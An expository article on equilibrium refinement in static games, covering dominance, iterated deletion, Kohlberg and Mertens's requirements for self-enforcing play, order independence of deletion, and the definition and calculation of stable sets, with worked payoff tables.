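# Strategic stability and dominance arguments in static games with many equilibria

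## Static games, equilibrium and dominance

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what a person gets depends on other people's choices as well as her own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern launched the field with a book in 1944, and it has since become a standard tool in economics and spread to biology, political science and computer science (Apt 2011, *A Primer on Strategic Games*). In a static game, the simplest kind, all players choose once, at the same time, and each receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. The central concept of game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

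In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens asked which of a game's equilibria are self-enforcing, meaning that rational players would stick to them even though nobody could force them to. Central to their theory, called strategic stability, is the deletion of dominated strategies, which are choices that some other choice matches or beats whatever the opponents do. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, call verifying the full conditions of stability in an application "a forbidding task", and they recommend repeated deletion of dominated strategies as one way to narrow down the equilibria without doing so. This deletion can often be done by hand, so it is useful to know how many equilibria dominance arguments can remove when a static game has several.

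Kohlberg and Mertens imagine players who sit in separate cubicles, hear the same recommendation, which names a strategy for each player, and then play once. Players have no reputations to protect and cannot punish anyone in a later round. Whether the recommendation is self-enforcing depends only on what each player concludes, alone, from the payoffs and from the thought that the others are reasoning about them too.

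### Strategies and equilibrium

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is a single choice from a player's set. The normal form can also represent a game that unfolds in stages, in which case a pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every point at which the player might have to act. The players in effect choose their plans simultaneously and in advance. A static game can therefore include an option to leave before play begins, or to burn money first.

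A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to a player's pure strategies, and players rank mixed strategies by expected payoff. A best reply is a strategy that no other strategy of the same player beats, given what the opponents do. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a combination in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. In symbols, write $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The combination $s$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $t_i$,

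$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(t_i, s_{-i}).$$

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. Some games have no other kind. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give this one, in which player 1 chooses the row, player 2 the column, and player 1's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
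|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

One player would gain by switching strategies in each of the four cells, so no pure equilibrium exists. If player 2 plays L with probability *y*, player 1 expects 2*y* from T and 1 − *y* from B, so she is indifferent when *y* = 1/3. Similarly, player 2 is indifferent when player 1 plays T with probability 1/2. These two probabilities form the only equilibrium.

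It may seem odd for player 2 to choose his probabilities to keep player 1 indifferent. Hillas and Kohlberg prefer to interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what he will do, which doesn't require anyone to randomize.

An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse, so that "≥" above becomes ">" for every alternative. As van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, strict equilibria are always in pure strategies, because a player who mixes in equilibrium does equally well from each pure strategy in the mixture and so would lose nothing by switching to one of them.

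### Strict and weak dominance

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy of the same player, pure or mixed, gives a higher expected payoff whatever the opponents do. A mixed strategy can dominate even when no pure strategy does. Suppose the opponent has two moves, and a player's first strategy yields 1 against either. The second yields 3 against one move and 0 against the other, and the third yields the reverse. Neither the second nor the third dominates the first, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss does, because it yields 1.5 on average against either move.

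Deleting a strategy from the game can expose others. Apt illustrates the process, known as iterated dominance, with a game of the same shape as this one:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 0 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates B, and M strictly dominates R. T does not yet strictly dominate C, because the two tie at 2 in column R. Eliminating R removes the tie, and T then strictly dominates C. Player 2, now sure of facing T, prefers M's payoff of 3 to L's 0, so only (T, M) is left. The first step assumes that the players are rational, the second also that each knows the other is rational, and the third also that each knows that the other knows this.

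Deleting strictly dominated strategies does not reduce the number of equilibria. Nash observed that no equilibrium can use a strictly dominated strategy, since the player would do better with the strategy that dominates it. Apt gives the general result that, in finite games, the equilibria stay exactly the same after any number of rounds of deletion.

A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, never does worse and sometimes does better. A strategy that is not weakly dominated is admissible. An equilibrium can use an inadmissible strategy, because that strategy may do worse only in situations that have probability zero in the equilibrium. Nash's paper contains an example in which two players each have two strategies, and both get 1 if each plays the first and 0 otherwise. The first strategy weakly dominates the second for both players, but it is still an equilibrium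 for each to play the second, since neither can raise the payoff above 0 alone. Nash labelled it "an example of instability".

The case against playing weakly dominated strategies is less secure than the case against playing strictly dominated ones. A player who is certain of what the others will do may lose nothing by playing a weakly dominated strategy. The argument against it holds only if the player has some doubt, however small, about what the others will do, and Apt leaves the question open as "a more subtle issue". The order in which one deletes weakly dominated strategies can also affect which strategies remain.

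Two facts nonetheless hold for every finite game and every order of deletion. Apt states as a theorem that deleting weakly dominated strategies may lose equilibria but never creates them, so any equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. This is also true of mixed equilibria, and because the smaller game must have an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, deletion can never remove them all. The second fact is that strict equilibria always survive. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best reply to the opponents' strategies. Every other strategy does worse against them, so none can dominate it, even weakly, and this remains true in every smaller game that still contains the equilibrium.

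### A game in which deletion settles the matter

The following game is small enough to solve completely, and weak dominance does in it everything one could ask.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The profile (B, L) is a strict equilibrium, because player 1 would fall from 4 to 2 by switching to T, and player 2 would fall from 1 to 0 by switching to R. The profile (T, R) is also an equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2 and would get 0 from B, and player 2 gets 5 from either L or R. The profile (T, L) is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would switch to B to get 4.

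Suppose player 2 plays L with probability *y*. T gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and B gives him 4*y* on average, so T is a best reply whenever *y* is at most 1/2. Player 2 is indifferent between his columns when player 1 plays T for certain, so T combined with any *y* between 0 and 1/2 is an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is (B, L), because if player 1 gives B any probability at all, player 2 strictly prefers L, and against L player 1 strictly prefers B. The equilibria therefore form two connected pieces, or components. One is the point (B, L), and the other is a segment of equilibria in which player 1 plays T and the payoffs are (2, 5).

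L weakly dominates R because both give player 2 the same payoff against T, while L gives 1 and R gives 0 against B. Once R is deleted, player 1 gets 2 from T and 4 from B, so B strictly dominates T and only (B, L) remains. These deletions eliminate every equilibrium with T, because each requires player 2 to play R at least half the time.

The players can reason through the same steps in their cubicles. Suppose the recommendation is (T, R). Player 2 sees that R never earns him more than L and earns him less if player 1 disobeys, so he has no reason to risk playing R. Player 1 can work this out, so she expects him to play L and plays B. If the recommendation is (B, L), neither player has a reason to deviate.

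Hillas and Kohlberg draw the game as a tree. Player 1 moves first and can end the game by playing T. If she plays B, player 2 chooses between L and R. R is then a threat that player 2 would not carry out, because once player 1 has played B, choosing R would lower his payoff by 1. (T, R) is an equilibrium only because player 1 believes the threat and, as long as she does, player 2 never has to act on it. Hillas and Kohlberg credit the economist Reinhard Selten with the insight, in 1965, that two irrational expectations can each make the other look rational.

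### What later conditions add to Nash's

Selten's insight started a search for conditions stronger than Nash's, and four of them recur in the literature on stability.

- Backward induction requires that what the players expect of the whole game agree with self-enforcing play from every later point onward, including points that they do not expect to reach.
- Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed, adds explicit beliefs about how play has gone so far, and requires every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game given those beliefs.
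- Perfect equilibrium, from Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, requires each strategy to remain a best reply when the opponents make mistakes, for at least one pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero.
- Proper equilibrium, from Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, requires in addition that a player make a costlier mistake with far smaller probability than a cheaper one.

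All four rule out the equilibria with T in the tree just described, but they differ in the information they require about a game. Van Damme notes that every Nash equilibrium of a truly simultaneous game is sequential, since no player ever acts at a point that play has failed to reach. Sequential equilibrium would therefore not exclude (T, R) if the table were taken by itself, whereas perfect equilibrium would. Van Damme also reports that the perfect equilibria of a two-player normal form are exactly the equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Selten concluded that the normal form did not adequately represent a game with stages, but Kohlberg and Mertens disagreed.

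Backward induction and dominance can also give different results. In another of Hillas and Kohlberg's examples, player 1 can play T and take a payoff of 5, or play B and enter a further game. In that game she chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses C, L or R without seeing her choice.

| | C | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **BU** | 0, 0 | 8, 5 | 6, 3 |
| **BD** | 7, 6 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |

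No strategy in this game dominates another, even weakly, so there are no dominated strategies to delete. In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the 5 and player 2 would play L and C with probability 1/2 each if player 1 entered. Player 1 would then get an average of 4 from BU and 3.5 from BD. But the further game, considered alone, has only three equilibrium outcomes, which give player 1 payoffs of 8, 7 and 6. These are all above 5, so she should enter whichever outcome the players expect. Backward induction therefore removes the equilibria with T.

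### Refinement and selection

Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish refinement, which discards equilibria that are not self-enforcing, from selection, which chooses among those that are. Refinement involves finding conditions that any reasonable way of playing must meet. The aim of selection is to narrow the prediction, ideally to a single equilibrium, and the central work on it is a 1988 book by John Harsanyi and Selten. Govindan and Wilson, however, use "equilibrium selection" for work that Hillas and Kohlberg would call refinement.

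Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate this with a game in which two players get 10 each if they coordinate on one combination, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and nothing if they fail to match. They concede that the equilibrium paying 1 is unintuitive but maintain that it is "quite self-enforcing". A player in a cubicle who has heard that recommendation, and expects the other to follow it, gets 1 by complying and 0 by playing for the better outcome. Because the equilibrium is strict, repeated deletion of dominated strategies cannot eliminate it, and the same is true in a milder version of the game with payoffs of 3 and 1. Refinement was meant only to eliminate equilibria that rational players would abandon, so it does not fail if dominance leaves both equilibria of such a game in place.

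## What Kohlberg and Mertens required of a self-enforcing equilibrium

In 1986, Kohlberg and Mertens first listed six properties that a theory of self-enforcing play should have, then looked for a definition that would satisfy them. They use "solution" for whatever is self-enforcing in a game according to the theory. A solution may be a set of equilibria, and a game may have several solutions.

- Existence: every game has at least one solution. Otherwise a theory could meet the other requirements by assigning no solution to awkward games.
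- Connectedness: a solution is a single connected piece of the set of equilibria. Its members should amount to one pattern of behaviour, and a theory that lumped unrelated equilibria together would predict very little.
- Backward induction: in a game with stages, a solution contains at least one equilibrium that satisfies backward induction, such as a sequential equilibrium. The reason is Selten's, that a plan does not enforce itself if it relies on a threat nobody would carry out.
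- Invariance: games with the same reduced normal form have the same solutions. The reduced normal form is the table that remains after removing every pure strategy that duplicates another strategy or a mixture of others. Such duplicates give the players nothing new to choose.
- Admissibility: no equilibrium in a solution uses a weakly dominated strategy, since the player could switch to something that is never worse and sometimes better.
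- Iterated dominance: a solution contains a solution of any game that results from deleting a weakly dominated strategy. If rational players never choose the strategy, taking it away should not destroy the solution.

### The case against weakly dominated strategies

No Nash equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy, so admissibility excludes only equilibria that use weakly dominated ones. Kohlberg and Mertens considered admissibility a fundamental requirement, according to van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991). The case for it is that a player has some doubt, however slight, about what her opponents will do. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler describe admissibility as the idea that a player rules out none of her opponents' strategies entirely. Hillas and Kohlberg give a similar reason, that a solution should not depend on a player being absolutely certain that the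 others will follow it.

Earlier refinements do not rule out weakly dominated strategies. Sequential equilibria can use them, and so can Selten's perfect equilibria when the trembles affect individual moves in a game tree. Perfection ensures that each move is undominated, as van Damme explains, but a plan made up of undominated moves can still be dominated as a whole. Hillas and Kohlberg mention a game of Mertens's in which every perfect equilibrium of the tree uses a weakly dominated strategy.

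Kohlberg and Mertens then considered the stronger claim that, if rational players never choose dominated strategies and all of them know this, "deletion of such strategies can have no impact on strategic stability". Taken literally, this means that a self-enforcing equilibrium stays self-enforcing through any number of deletions. Kohlberg and Mertens found that no theory could satisfy the claim in that form. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, quotes the passage and reports that game theorists disagree about whether a solution should have to satisfy iterated dominance at all, partly because of doubts about what players must know before they can delete weakly dominated strategies.

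### Whether the tree matters

Selten, and later Kreps and Wilson, worked from the game tree. As Hillas and Kohlberg read Selten, his problem was what to prescribe in parts of the game that play does not reach, and the normal form, a table of plans and payoffs, does not mark those parts. Kreps and Wilson's criterion, sequential equilibrium, needs the players' beliefs at every information set, a situation where a player has to move knowing only some of what has happened. Two trees with the same normal form can therefore have different sequential equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg note that replacing one choice among three alternatives with two successive choices between two can change them.

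Kohlberg and Mertens counted this against sequential equilibrium. In van Damme's account, they argue that a rational player can work out before the game what she would do in every contingency. A theory could hardly prescribe one action in advance and a different one when the time came to act. The players therefore lose nothing by choosing complete plans at the outset, and the normal form lists exactly those plans. Since they can also randomize, adding one of their mixtures to the table as an extra row gives them no new option. On this argument, only the reduced normal form matters.

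Hillas and Kohlberg argue for a still broader invariance. If every player has the same best replies to every belief in two games, then whatever is self-enforcing in one is self-enforcing in the other. They illustrate it with these two games:

| First game | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

| Second game | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

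The second game comes from the first by subtracting 7 from player 1's payoff whenever player 2 plays L, and 7 from player 2's payoff whenever player 1 plays T. Neither player controls whether she loses the 7, so no best reply changes. But (T, L) is the better equilibrium for both players in the first game and much the worse in the second. If the invariance is right, whether an equilibrium is self-enforcing cannot depend on how good it is for the players jointly. Hillas and Kohlberg add that they do not claim the same about which equilibrium people will actually play.

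Much of the disagreement with Selten is about how to treat mistakes. Harsanyi and Selten attach a small probability of error to every move, so the game tree matters, because the number and arrangement of the moves affect how often each plan goes wrong. Kohlberg and Mertens assume instead that the game as written already includes any chance of error. Hillas and Kohlberg consider this approach more general, since one can always write the error probabilities into the game and then analyse the result. That seems right, though it leaves the modeller to specify the errors.

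The normal form also preserves more of the tree than one might expect. Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, cite a result of van Damme and of Kohlberg and Mertens that a proper equilibrium of a normal form induces a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. One can therefore find an equilibrium that satisfies backward induction without looking at the tree. Even so, invariance and backward induction cannot both hold for a theory that names a single equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg show this with a game from the 1986 paper:

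| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (leave) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **M** (enter) | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| **B** (enter) | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

Player 1 can end the game by choosing T, which gives her 1, or enter and choose M or B without player 2 seeing her choice. The subgame after entry is zero-sum, and in its only equilibrium player 2 plays L and R with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 therefore expects 0 from entering, so she chooses T.

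Now add another way of entering, Y. A chance device ends the game with T's payoffs with probability α, and otherwise the game continues as if she had chosen M. Player 1 could produce Y herself by randomizing between T and M, so the reduced normal form is still the table above. Backward induction, however, now gives a different answer. With α = 4/5, Y earns player 1 an average of 1.2 against L and 0.4 against R. If player 2 still mixed equally, Y would earn 0.8, so he does better to play R more often. He stops where B and Y earn the same, which is when L has probability 1/3. In general, the probability of L is

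$$\frac{4-3\alpha}{8-4\alpha}.$$

Player 1 takes T in every version, because entering is always worth less than 1. Only the prediction of player 2's response to entry changes. Invariance requires a solution that does not depend on α, but backward induction requires a different probability of L for each α. A set of equilibria can satisfy both requirements. T is a best reply whenever the probability of L is between 1/4 and 3/4, and the segment of equilibria with those probabilities includes every value the formula gives.

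### A game with two answers

Admissibility and iterated dominance also conflict if a solution has to be a single equilibrium. The game that shows this, again from the 1986 paper, is even simpler:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (top) | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** (middle) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** (bottom) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

T strictly dominates both M and B, so player 1 plays T in every equilibrium. Player 2 then gets 2 whatever he does, so T with any mixture of L and R is an equilibrium. Player 1 cares about the mixture, since she gets 3 if he plays L and 2 if he plays R.

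Suppose the analyst deletes B first. L and R both give player 2 a payoff of 2 against T, but against M he gets 1 from L and 0 from R. So L weakly dominates R, and admissibility leaves only (T, L). If the analyst deletes M first, L and R still tie against T, but against B player 2 gets 0 from L and 1 from R. So R weakly dominates L, and admissibility leaves only (T, R).

If deleting a dominated strategy could never change the solution, the solution would have to be both (T, L) alone and (T, R) alone, which is impossible. As van Damme notes, this strong form of iterated dominance is therefore incompatible with every game having a solution. Kohlberg and Mertens weakened it so that a solution only has to contain a solution of the smaller game. Here the solution must contain (T, L), the only admissible equilibrium once B is deleted, and (T, R), the only one once a different dominated strategy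 is deleted. It must also be connected, so it contains every equilibrium between them and is the whole segment.

The weaker requirement can still eliminate equilibria. Deleting a dominated strategy may remove some members of a solution, but it must not remove all of them. In the game from the previous section with payoffs (2, 5), (4, 1) and (0, 0), deleting R eliminates every equilibrium with T and leaves only (B, L). Any solution of that game must therefore contain (B, L), and because a solution must be connected, it cannot also contain the equilibria with T.

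Hillas and Kohlberg trace the contradiction to the motives behind the two requirements. Under admissibility, strategies that nobody expects a player to use still matter, at least for breaking ties. Iterated dominance lets the analyst delete some of those same strategies as irrelevant because they are dominated. To argue for (T, L), the analyst does both, ignoring B because player 1 would never play it and then preferring L to R in case she plays M, which she would never play either.

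Asking which mistake is more likely doesn't settle player 2's choice either, because each choice makes the mistake it guards against the more likely one. Myerson's proper equilibrium assumes that a mistake is far less likely than another if it lowers the player's payoff more. If player 2 plays L, playing M by mistake lowers player 1's payoff by 2 and playing B lowers it by 3, so M is the more likely mistake and L is player 2's better choice. If he plays R, M still lowers her payoff by 2 but B lowers it by only 1, so B is the more likely mistake and R is his better choice.

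### When the order of deletion matters

The two answers in this game depend on weak dominance. Deleting only strictly dominated strategies removes both M and B, in either order, and leaves player 2 with both columns. Apt (2018), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, reviews the proofs that the order of strict deletion doesn't affect the result in any finite game, whether the dominating strategies are pure or mixed. A strategy that does better against everything the opponents can do still does better after they lose some of their options. If the dominating strategy is deleted because a third strategy dominates it, the third also dominates the strategy that the deleted one dominated. Apt combines such facts with Newman's Lemma (1942), which says that if a step-by-step process must stop, and any two paths that split after one step can be rejoined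 later, then all paths end in the same place.

Finiteness is essential here. Suppose a player may name any number below 1 and receives that number as her payoff. Whatever number she names, a larger one strictly dominates it, so one could delete everything except 0.5, or everything except 0.9. Apt credits Martin Dufwenberg and Mark Stegeman with showing in 2002 that the order of deletion can matter for strict dominance in infinite games, and with finding conditions under which it does not.

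Weak dominance is less robust because it can depend on a single opposing strategy. With B gone, L beats R only because of M, and once M goes too, the dominance goes with it. An obvious remedy is to fix the order by rule, for instance by deleting all the weakly dominated strategies at once in each round. Hillas and Kohlberg object that such rules contain hidden assumptions, and give this game as an example:

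| | X | Y | Z | Weakly dominated at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | no |
| **C** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | yes |

A weakly dominates both C and D. If both are deleted in the first round, X strictly dominates Y and Z, and then A beats B, which leaves (A, X). But if (A, X) is the likely outcome, player 2 has reason to consider D much less likely than C, because against X, C does as well as A for player 1 while D does worse. If only D is deleted in the first round, an equal mixture of X and Y strictly dominates Z. With Z gone, A weakly dominates B but only ties with C, so B is deleted and the process stops with A and C left for player 1 and X and Y for player 2. Deleting in rounds thus assumes, without support from the payoffs, that strategies deleted in the same round are about equally unlikely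 and that those deleted later are far more likely than those deleted earlier.

In some games, however, the order makes no real difference even for weak dominance. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified an important class of them, and the condition concerns ties. Suppose that, given what everyone else does, some player is indifferent between two of her strategies. Then everyone else must be indifferent between them too. In symbols, for all players $i$ and $j$, all strategies $r_i$ and $t_i$ of player $i$, and all choices $s_{-i}$ of the others,

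$$u_i(r_i, s_{-i}) = u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; u_j(r_i, s_{-i}) = u_j(t_i, s_{-i}).$$

The condition is called "transference of decisionmaker indifference". When it holds, and the analyst deletes only strategies that are weakly dominated by pure strategies, every order of deletion leads to the same game, apart from strategy names and duplicates. Dominance by mixed strategies needs a slightly stronger condition, which Koriyama and Núñez describe as equivalent to the first for generic payoffs, meaning all payoffs except a negligible set.

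The T/M/B game fails the condition because, when player 1 plays T, player 2 is indifferent between L and R, but player 1 gets 3 from one and 2 from the other. If player 1 got 3 from T in both columns, the condition would hold. The two orders would still end in different cells, (T, L) and (T, R), but the payoffs in both would be (3, 2).

In a multistage example by van Damme, the trouble also comes from a tie for one player that is not a tie for the other. Player 1 gets 2 if she stays out or if she enters and player 2 ends the game at once. Player 2 gets 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. One order of deletion follows backward induction and ends with player 1 staying out. Another corresponds to reading her entry as a sign of what she plans to do next, and ends with player 2 stopping the game for payoffs of (2, 2).

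Such ties are rare in games with stages. In an earlier version of their paper, Marx and Swinkels report that the normal form of any generic game tree satisfies their condition. In a tree without chance moves or coincidental ties, a player is indifferent between two plans, given what the others do, only if both lead to the same endpoint. Every player then gets the same payoff from either plan.

For games that fail the condition, Marx and Swinkels define a more restrictive procedure, nice weak dominance. It deletes a weakly dominated strategy only if, whenever the player is indifferent between that strategy and the one that dominates it, every other player is indifferent too. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result, and ordinary weak deletion, in any order, never leaves more strategies than this procedure does. In the T/M/B game, it deletes M and B and keeps both columns.

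Even if every order of deletion leads to the same equilibrium, that equilibrium can fail the other requirements. Koriyama and Núñez construct a game with unshared ties in which such an equilibrium is not proper. The deletions begin by removing a column that player 2 would never choose on purpose. But choosing that column is the mistake that hurts him least, and if player 1 allowed for it, she would leave the equilibrium. Koriyama and Núñez prove that if a game satisfies the stronger version of the condition on ties and deletion reduces it to one outcome, that outcome is proper and is the game's only stable one.

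### Why a solution can be a set

Given these contradictions, Hillas and Kohlberg prefer to keep all the requirements rather than give some up to keep single equilibria. They think insisting on a single equilibrium is a mistake, and they argue for this with the following game. Player 1 can stop at once with T. If she plays B, player 2 can stop with L or continue with R. After R, player 1 chooses U or D.

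| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **BU** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **BD** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Backward induction gives a single answer. Player 1 would choose D at the end, so player 2 would choose R, and player 1 therefore stops with T. But B earns player 1 at most 2, while T guarantees her 3, so player 2 would move only if player 1 had already acted irrationally. He then seems to have little reason to count on her to choose sensibly between U and D. L is better for him if she goes on to choose U, and R is better if she chooses D. Player 1 doesn't need to know which he would choose, since T is best for her either way. The game's only stable set consists of all the strategy combinations in which player 1 plays T.

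The set is smaller when player 2's choice matters more to player 1. If L pays (4, 1) instead of (1, 1), player 1 stops only if she thinks L is no more likely than R. The stable set then consists of T combined with every mixture that gives L a probability of at most 1/2.

This fits the interpretation of a mixed strategy as other players' uncertainty about what someone will do. If player 1 does not need a precise estimate, a theory does not have to supply one. But Hillas and Kohlberg call their own understanding "very incomplete and sketchy", and they point out a difficulty with three players. Suppose a third player's choice affects nobody else, but her best choice depends on whether player 2 would play L or R. She needs a precise estimate, and the set does not give her one. Hillas and Kohlberg see a sense in which the set still represents the players' uncertainty, but no way to formalize it.

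In most games with stages, a solution that is a set of equilibria still predicts a single outcome. Kohlberg and Mertens showed that the equilibria of any finite game form finitely many components, and Kreps and Wilson had shown that a generic game tree has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes. Van Damme explains that all the equilibria in a component of such a game therefore lead to the same outcome. They differ only in what players would do at points that play does not reach.

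The definition that Kohlberg and Mertens proposed in 1986 did not always satisfy connectedness or backward induction, two of the six requirements, and they regarded it as a first attempt. Van Damme reports that Mertens later proved that a revised definition satisfies all six.

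## How stable sets are defined

Selten's perfect equilibrium has to survive only one pattern of trembles. A stricter test, true perfection, would require an equilibrium to survive every pattern. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, say that this test originally motivated Kohlberg and Mertens's definition. Some games have no equilibrium that survives every pattern. In the T/M/B game, trembles towards M make L better for player 2 and trembles towards B make R better, so no single equilibrium survives both.

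Kohlberg and Mertens therefore applied the test to sets of equilibria. A set passes if every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. This member may differ from one perturbation to another. Because the set of all equilibria passes trivially, they also required a stable set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller closed set inside it passes.

### Three kinds of perturbation

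In 1986 they proposed three versions of this definition, which differ in what counts as a small perturbation. De Stefano Grigis (2015), in *Essays on Nash Equilibrium Refinements*, a thesis he wrote under Mertens, restates them:

- Hyperstable sets survive every small change in the payoffs, both in the game itself and in every game with the same reduced normal form.
- Fully stable sets survive every small restriction on the players' strategies. Each player must choose from a flat-sided region of mixed strategies that nearly fills her original set but excludes its edges, so that she always gives every pure strategy some probability.
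- Stable sets survive every small tremble. A tremble shifts all of a player's pure strategies by the same amount towards one and the same mixed strategy.

Every game has a hyperstable set, a fully stable set and a stable set. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that the graph of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria is a deformed copy of the space of games. Govindan and Wilson sketch this graph as a curve. The curve may double back, which produces equilibria that vanish when payoffs change in one direction, but it has no gaps. Every game therefore has at least one component of equilibria that is close to equilibria of all neighbouring games. That component contains a hyperstable set, which contains a fully stable set, which contains a stable set, because a smaller set can be enough when it must be robust to fewer perturbations.

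Hyperstable and fully stable sets can include equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. The following game shows how:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

L strictly dominates R, so player 2 plays L. Player 1 then gets 1 from A or B, but A weakly dominates B because it also yields 1 against R. The only admissible equilibrium is (A, L).

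A hyperstable set of this game must also contain (B, L). If player 1's payoff at (B, L) rises above 1 by any amount, however small, B becomes her only best reply to L, and (B, L) becomes the only equilibrium.

Full stability leads to (B, L) for a different reason. Suppose player 1 must choose among three mixtures, or combinations of them. The mixtures give A, B and C probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Player 2 plays R by mistake with probability 0.001. The first mixture, which is close to A, then earns player 1 about 0.980, and the second, which is close to B, earns her about 0.989. She chooses the second because it carries less risk of playing C, and this outweighs the slight danger that player 2 plays R. She still prefers it if all the mistakes shrink in proportion, so a fully stable set must contain (B, L).

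De Stefano Grigis traces the problem to how perturbations of a player's own strategies affect her choice. The trembles in the definition of stable sets avoid this effect. Player 1 makes the same mistakes whether she intends A or B, so they cancel out when she compares the two. Only player 2's mistakes affect the comparison, and they favour A. The stable set of this game is the single point (A, L).

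### Calculating a stable set

Formally, the definition of stable sets replaces every pure strategy $s_i$ of player $i$ with

$$(1-\delta_i)\,s_i+\delta_i\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is a small positive number and $\sigma_i$ is a mixed strategy that gives every pure strategy positive probability. A player who intends $s_i$ carries it out with probability $1-\delta_i$ and otherwise follows $\sigma_i$. A closed set of equilibria passes the test if, for every distance $\varepsilon>0$, there is a bound $\delta_0>0$ such that the perturbed game has an equilibrium within $\varepsilon$ of the set whenever every $\delta_i$ is below $\delta_0$, whatever the mixtures $\sigma_i$. A stable set is a minimal set that passes.

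In the T/M/B game, let player 1's tremble give M probability *m* and B probability *b*. She intends T, which strictly dominates both, so she ends up playing M with probability $\delta_1 m$ and B with probability $\delta_1 b$. Compared with R, L earns player 2 the same against T, 1 more against M and 1 less against B. His expected gain from L over R is therefore

$$\delta_1(m-b).$$

If *m* is larger than *b*, he chooses L, and the only equilibrium of the perturbed game is close to (T, L). If *b* is larger, the only equilibrium is close to (T, R). If *m* and *b* are equal, he is indifferent, and the perturbed game has equilibria close to each of these points. Any set that passes must therefore contain both (T, L) and (T, R). These are enough, so the stable set consists of two separate points and excludes the equilibria between them.

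For two-player games, Govindan and Wilson give an equivalent test that avoids limits. Apart from minimality, a closed set of equilibria is stable exactly when, for every mixed profile $\tau$ that uses all pure strategies, there are a member $\sigma^\circ$ of the set, a profile $\tilde\sigma$ and a number $\lambda$ with $0<\lambda\le 1$ such that each player's part of $\lambda\sigma^\circ+(1-\lambda)\tilde\sigma$ is a best reply both to $\sigma^\circ$ and to $\lambda\tau+(1-\lambda)\tilde\sigma$. In the T/M/B game, if $\tau$ makes M more likely than B, then (T, L) can serve as both $\sigma^\circ$ and $\tilde\sigma$, with $\lambda$ small. T is always player 1's best reply, and L is a best reply for player 2 both to T alone and to T mixed with a small weight on $\tau$.

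### Deleting strategies

The link between stable sets and dominance is Proposition 6 of the 1986 paper. A stable set of a game contains a stable set of any game that results from deleting either

- (A) a weakly dominated strategy, or
- (B) a strategy that is an inferior reply at every equilibrium in the set.

The proof starts with small trembles in the smaller game, which lacks the deleted strategy *s*. It then restores *s* and adds a tiny probability *z* that the player who has this strategy trembles towards it. The result is an ordinary perturbation of the original game, so it has an equilibrium near the stable set.

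In that equilibrium, the player plays *s* only through the tremble *z*. In case (A), the opponents' trembles give every combination of their strategies positive probability, so *s* does strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it. In case (B), some other strategy is strictly better than *s* at each member of the set and, by continuity, at equilibria close enough to the set. As *z* shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach an equilibrium of the perturbed smaller game that is still near the stable set. The members of the stable set reached this way survive all small trembles in the smaller game, and they include a minimal set that does so.

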